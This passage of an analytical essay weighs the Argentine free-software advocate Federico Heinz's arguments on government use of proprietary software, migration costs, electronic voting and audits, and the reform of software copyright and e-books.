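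An administration that does not control its programs therefore does not fully control its own acts. Heinz wants the state to use programs that it can obtain from several sources, have maintained by anyone it chooses, open to public audit and adapt to its needs. He says that using proprietary software in government is "always" a betrayal of public trust, and that republican principles should not carry a price tag. He took a similar position on his own software in the 2011 interview, saying he was happy to pay for software but would not accept, even as a gift, a licence that left him at a supplier's mercy.

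The change makes the argument harder for a proprietary supplier to defeat by quoting a lower price, but "always" makes the principle too broad. Taken strictly, it would also rule out processors whose internal design the public cannot inspect, and Heinz does not demand that. Accountability matters most where a program decides something about a person, such as a tax bill or a nationality. It is much less clear that a town hall betrays its citizens by designing a poster in a proprietary drawing program.

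### The cost of changing

Microsoft had objected in Peru that licence fees are a small part of the cost of software. In his essay, Heinz dismisses the related complaints that free programs lack features and are expensive to introduce as excuses for a "cowardly unwillingness" to set responsible policies. He writes that missing features can always be added, and that a low initial fee is irrelevant if leaving the supplier later is very expensive.

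His point about leaving is good. An office that compares this year's licence fee with the cost of migration should also count what it will pay to get out later. His reply on features is less convincing. He had acknowledged in the 2001 paper that someone who needs a missing program must wait for another person to write it or pay for the work, and an agency with a deadline may be unable to do either.

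In the German version, Heinz goes further and claims that switching costs disappear permanently after one move to free software. In a text box printed with the essay, Matthias Kirschner of the Free Software Foundation Europe describes a counterexample. The German Foreign Office, once a model for free software in the federal government, decided to return to proprietary programs on its laptops and some of its servers, citing missing functions, higher costs and poor usability. Kirschner blames bad management, saying the ministry did not involve staff in the process, left them to choose between GNU/Linux and Windows, and spent €80,000 on studies instead of solving the technical problems. Even if he is right, the ministry faced switching costs twice.

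*Lessons from open source in the Mexican government* (Edge, 2025) reports on an official who led several moves away from proprietary suppliers, some successful and some not. In Uruguay, the head of the software industry's chamber told a Senate committee that forced migration would bring the state enormous costs and headaches, according to the Partido Pirata de Uruguay's *Respuesta a carta de la CUTI de parte del Partido Pirata*. The party replied that free software might cost more, but that nobody could know without studying the government's needs. That answer is more defensible than calling the objection an excuse.

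The UNESCO guide also treats migration as a substantial task, and recommends a survey of existing systems, a cost analysis, training and the support of the staff. The organisation may have to keep one machine running the old program for files that are hard to convert. The guide suggests replacing everyday applications first and the operating system later, because changing everything at once is faster but riskier. It says servers are among the easiest things to migrate, because users hardly notice the change. In Rosario, too, free software got much further on the servers than on the workstations.

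### Could a contract do the same?

Heinz assumes that the customer is weak. The 2001 paper describes the user as almost always smaller and less powerful than the supplier, and the essay calls licence conditions non-negotiable. This assumption is true of a small municipality but less so of a national government, which can refuse to buy unless the supplier accepts its terms. Those terms could include open formats, access to the source code, deadlines for repairs and the right to bring in another firm. *El estado y el software*, which also favours free software, proposes a law to set the conditions for suppliers, so that individual officials do not have to judge them alone.

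Code escrow also offers some protection. The supplier deposits the source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier closes down or stops maintaining the program. This reduces the risk of losing access, but it does not help an office that is only unhappy with the price or quality of the service. The deposited code may also be out of date, and new programmers would need time to learn it.

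Neither arrangement normally lets citizens examine the program or provinces share copies of it. A government could negotiate those rights too, but it would then have bought most of what a free licence grants from the start. The case for free software is strongest when the state pays for a new program, because it can set the licence before it depends on a supplier. For existing systems, the argument supports open formats and a guaranteed right to inspect and repair the software, and free software is the most reliable way to obtain them. Dragan's bill, with its permits and its rule on open formats, was closer to that position than Heinz's demand that the state use only free software everywhere.

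## What has he argued about electronic voting and copyright?

Heinz asks for paper ballots in elections rather than free software. He argues that expert inspection of a voting computer cannot replace a count that any voter can follow. His reasoning works well against machines that store votes in memory, but less well against machines that print a ballot the voter can read. He agrees that copyright law should treat programs as written works, but sketches an incomplete proposal for much shorter terms and compulsory publication of source code.

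### Why a secret vote is hard to check

Bank customers can check their payments against a statement and complain about errors, but voters can't check their votes this way because nothing may connect a vote to the person who cast it. If people could prove how they had voted, others could buy or extort their votes. With paper, voters see what is on their own ballot before they put it in a box, where it mixes with the rest. Party observers watch the box and then the count.

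A computer that records votes in its memory breaks this chain. The computer scientist Fernando Pastawski describes the problem in *Reforma Electoral y la experiencia del uso de nuevas tecnologías de información* (Murúa, Mosquera and colleagues, 2010), a collection from the Córdoba policy foundation FUNDEPS. The machine could add a vote for candidate A while showing the voter a vote for B, and neither the voter nor the observers would notice. They would have to trust the few people able to examine the machine.

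Heinz made this objection in "¿El voto electrónico mejora la democracia?" ("Does electronic voting improve democracy?"), published on Vía Libre's website in October 2006. The Mexican free-software developer Gunnar Wolf quotes two passages from it in *Voto electrónico*. In one, Heinz says a complete audit of voting machines isn't feasible, because very few specialists in the world could do it and they would need help from the manufacturer and all its suppliers. The specialists would have to guarantee that all the software was correct, which he considers impossible, and then confirm that the machines were running the same software on election day. He asks why voters who don't want to trust priests or companies should trust specialists. Anyone who can read, write and do simple arithmetic can check a traditional count, and he thinks voters must not give up that ability.

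"Impossible" is too strong, because programmers can prove mathematically that some small programs meet their specifications. But his last point is right, because a proof about the source code does not show which program a particular machine is running.

As an alternative to electronic voting, Heinz proposes that voters mark a paper form listing all the parties. An optical scanner would count the forms, and people could check the result by hand. He does not object to electronic counting, but considers digitising the act of voting "extremely dangerous for democracy".

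In 2008 Busaniche and Heinz edited *Voto electrónico: los riesgos de una ilusión*, which the foundation published. A library catalogue lists both as editors, but this does not show that Heinz wrote any of the chapters. The foundation's later publications on voting are separate from his work. In the prologue to a later collection, Ártica and Fundación Vía Libre discuss electronic voting in terms of the international human right to a secret vote. In *Voto electrónico en Paraguay*, Busaniche (2020) discusses the safeguards that Paraguay's planned system would need.

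Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later set a standard close to the one Heinz used. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* requires that citizens can check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Andrés Piazza, another contributor to the FUNDEPS collection, notes that the German machines had shown no clear signs of fraud. A post about the judgment appeared on the foundation's website three days later. Wolf credits it to Heinz, while TEDIC (2021), a Paraguayan digital-rights organisation, credits it to the foundation. The passage Wolf quotes gives the court's conclusion, so it adds little to what we know of Heinz's own views.

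### Would free software solve the problem?

Wolf writes that security experts and activists generally do not ask for free software in voting machines, because they recommend against using the machines at all. Heinz's argument leads to the same conclusion. Publishing the source code would make an audit easier to start, but ordinary voters would still depend on specialists.

Wolf also cites a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how to hide a back door in a compiler. The altered compiler inserts the back door whenever it compiles a chosen program. It also inserts the instructions for doing so whenever it compiles a new version of itself, so the source code of both programs looks clean. Even an electoral authority that compiled the published code itself would therefore have to trust its compiler.

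In November 2009 Brazil's electoral court invited experts to attack its voting machines, which Wolf describes as running free software. Sergio Freitas da Silva used cheap, homemade equipment to pick up the radiation the machines gave off, and worked out how each person was voting. He did not manage to alter any results, but he broke the secrecy of the vote without touching the software, so no licence could have prevented it.

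Heinz's two positions can be reconciled. When a passport program records a child under the wrong nationality, the family can see the error and demand a correction, which a free licence helps the state make. But a voter whose vote has gone to another candidate never finds out, and so has no reason to complain.

Some tension remains, because in 2001 Heinz relied on the qualified professionals who read published code, but in 2006 he asked why anyone should trust specialists. He could fairly answer, though he doesn't in the passages Wolf quotes, that a modern state can hardly keep its tax records without computers but can hold an election without them. Expert inspection may be the best check available for tax records, while a paper ballot gives voters a better one.

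### The trial in Marcos Juárez

In September 2010 the city of Marcos Juárez held the first election with electronic voting in the province of Córdoba. Heinz assessed it in "¿Aprendimos algo en Marcos Juárez?" ("Did we learn anything in Marcos Juárez?"), a signed article in the FUNDEPS collection. He accepts that the election itself was a success, with orderly voting and a fast count that the parties and the public accepted. As a test of the technology, he considers it useless. A pilot should look for the conditions under which a system fails, and this one took place under ideal conditions:

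- few people voted, and the winner had a large lead;
- the city had good infrastructure and well-educated voters;
- little was at stake, and the province's media were watching;
- the supplier hoped to win a much larger contract the following year.

He then argues that someone able to manipulate the machines would leave a minor election alone, let it build confidence in the system, and wait for a more important one. One would therefore expect a clean result whether or not anyone intended fraud. He also criticises the electoral board, whose audit consisted of letting the supplier's staff demonstrate the system. The provincial election would have 125 times as many voters, a closer contest and polling stations in much less favourable places.

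Heinz's point about the patient cheat is good, and it applies to any number of trouble-free trials. But he goes too far when he says that the election taught nothing new about the machines. Murúa and Mosquera, who observed it, reported that machines repeatedly stopped working and that officials or the supplier's technicians had to step in. Polling stations opened late, and some older voters needed help that put the secrecy of their vote at risk. These failures happened under the ideal conditions he describes and would have strengthened his case against using the system across the province.

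Even so, 84% of voters in the observers' survey rated the experience as good or very good, and 78% supported using electronic voting to elect the governor in 2011. Only 22% thought it endangered the secrecy of the vote. But the survey measured satisfaction, and being satisfied doesn't help voters see what the machine recorded.

### The case for electronic voting

Argentina's traditional voting system had real faults. Each party supplied its own ballots and voters chose one in the booth, so someone who stole a party's ballots could leave its supporters without one. Voters who wanted different parties for different offices had to cut the ballots up. An electronic voting screen can show every party and make it easy to split a vote. Martín Juárez Ferrer, a lawyer at FUNDEPS, points out that in Marcos Juárez the Radical party came fourth for mayor and council but second for the audit tribunal.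 He also reports that the election cost five to six times as much as a traditional one.

In *El voto electrónico*, the Peruvian political scientist Fernando Tuesta Soldevilla (2007) lists the general advantages of electronic voting as fewer votes lost to mistakes, faster results, fewer staff and lower costs. Slow or careless counting can also do political damage. El Cronista's *La política versus la ciencia* describes a primary in the province of Buenos Aires in which the provisional count put Esteban Bullrich narrowly ahead of Cristina Fernández. People expected the final count to reverse the result, and there were complaints of stolen ballots and tally sheets full of errors.

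Heinz's paper form would deal with several of these problems. It lists every party, so no party's ballots can go missing, and a scanner makes counting faster. Wolf adds that Mexican authorities usually publish estimates within two hours of the close of voting, so electronic voting would save little time. He also doubts that it would save money, because officials have to guard voting machines between elections, while paper ballots usually need guarding for only a few weeks. Researchers had shown that someone with brief access to a widely used US machine could reprogram it. Wolf defends the spoiled ballot as a form of protest, but this matters less in Argentina, where blank votes count in the official percentages and a screen can offer that choice.

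Machines that print a ballot are harder for Heinz to reject. In El Cronista's *Hubiese cambiado el resultado de las elecciones*, Alejandro Amor, then ombudsman of the city of Buenos Aires, distinguishes networked systems such as cash machines from unconnected printers that leave a paper record. *Consideraciones sobre el voto electrónico* explains that a machine that stores votes must keep data from which someone might reconstruct individual choices, whereas one that only prints doesn't need to keep any, and the printed ballots mix in the box as before. Juan Rial writes that a paper record lets a party observer ask for a recount and compare it with the machine's figures.

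Most of Heinz's argument about audits does not apply to such a system, because people can establish the result from the paper without examining the software. But a false total could go unnoticed unless voters read what the machine has printed and officials count at least a random sample by hand. Voters also still enter their choices on an electronic device, so an attack on secrecy like the one in Brazil remains possible.

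Since October 2025, Argentines have voted in national elections by marking a single paper ballot that lists all the parties. Officials count the ballots by hand. Some districts, including Salta, use ballot-printing machines in local elections. The national ballot resembles the one Heinz proposed in 2006, but ballots of this kind date from nineteenth-century Australia, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced the reform.

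### "Software vs. Copyright"

Copyright law can obstruct inspections of voting machines. In the essay collection *Argentina Copyleft*, Patricio Lorente of Wikimedia Argentina writes that manufacturers threatened to sue a university under US copyright law for studying their machines. In his chapter of the same book, "Software vs. Copyright", Heinz considers whether copyright in its present form suits programs at all.

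He begins by defending part of the existing law. He argues that programs are written works that communicate methods of calculation much as a score communicates music. Freedom of expression therefore covers programmers, and the public has a right of access to software as part of its culture. Copyright protects only the particular program, so other people may write different programs for the same task, while a patent can forbid them from doing so. In the United States, Heinz writes, someone can patent the use of a program to solve a problem without having written it.

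He then describes copyright as a bargain. The public grants the author a temporary monopoly, and in return the author makes the work public. He argues that software breaks the bargain in two ways:

1. **The term is too long.** A novel is usually still useful when its copyright expires. Heinz says that no program remains useful without changes for more than about five years, and that one released into the public domain after ten would already be useless.
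2. **The work can stay hidden.** Readers can study a book as soon as it is published. A software company can distribute only machine code, keep the source code secret and still hold the copyright. Heinz prints a short function that calculates a square root, with comments explaining each step, and then the same function as sixteen long numbers. He concludes that the public has been swindled.

Secrecy also harms programmers, who cannot learn from one another's work as other artists do. It makes plagiarism hard to prove, because the copied code may be hidden in a long list of numbers. Large companies can therefore use other people's code with little risk of being caught.

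He gives his remedy in one sentence, asking what software would be like if the negotiators of the 1970s had chosen a system similar to copyright but with drastically shorter terms and compulsory publication of source code. He doesn't say how long the term should be, when companies would have to publish, or what would happen if they refused.

His point about secrecy is more convincing than his point about the copyright term. Old code often survives in newer versions of a program, as Interbase's back-door account did for years. A ten-year-old program may be of little use as machine code alone, but programmers who have its source code can repair and adapt it. A shorter term would therefore achieve little unless the source code were also published.

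Requiring companies to publish their source code has a drawback that Heinz does not consider. Copyright leaves rivals free to write their own program for the same task, and he approves of that. If a company had to publish its code at once, rivals could learn its methods and write competing programs much sooner. Companies that depend on selling licences might then invest less. Heinz replies in general terms that free-software developers have shown copyright to be unnecessary. They have shown that people can produce a great deal of software without restrictive licences, but not that every kind of program would still be funded. Delaying publication would reduce the problem. For instance, companies could deposit their code, to be released when the copyright expires.

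A shorter copyright term could also weaken free software. The GPL's conditions depend on copyright, so once the copyright expired, a company could put the code into a closed product. Stallman raised this objection in 2009 against the Swedish Pirate Party's proposal for a five-year term. Compulsory publication would answer much of this objection, but only if it also applied to companies that gave up copyright and relied on secrecy and contracts instead.

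### Electronic books

In the same collection, Heinz's "De libros electrónicos, agua seca y otras quimeras" ("On electronic books, dry water and other chimeras") applies similar reasoning to publishing. He distinguishes the work, which an author writes, from the book, an industrial object that a publisher sells. A digital file removes the need for the object. People can copy it at almost no cost, and blind readers can read it in Braille or hear it read aloud. He mentions that researchers could analyse the text automatically, but he does not mention artificial intelligence in this essay, in "Software vs. Copyright" or in the Marcos Juárez article.

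Heinz argues that what publishers call an electronic book is a file that opens only on devices and programs they control. Their servers authorise and record each use, and if the servers shut down, the reader loses the book. Readers can lend a paper book, read it in private and keep it after the publisher goes bankrupt. This is a strong objection to the technical locks, but it does not support his description of the business as money for nothing, because publishers pay for editing and, in many cases, pay authors. Heinz says that a written work mainly requires its author's time, but he does not explain who would pay for that time if readers could copy every file freely.
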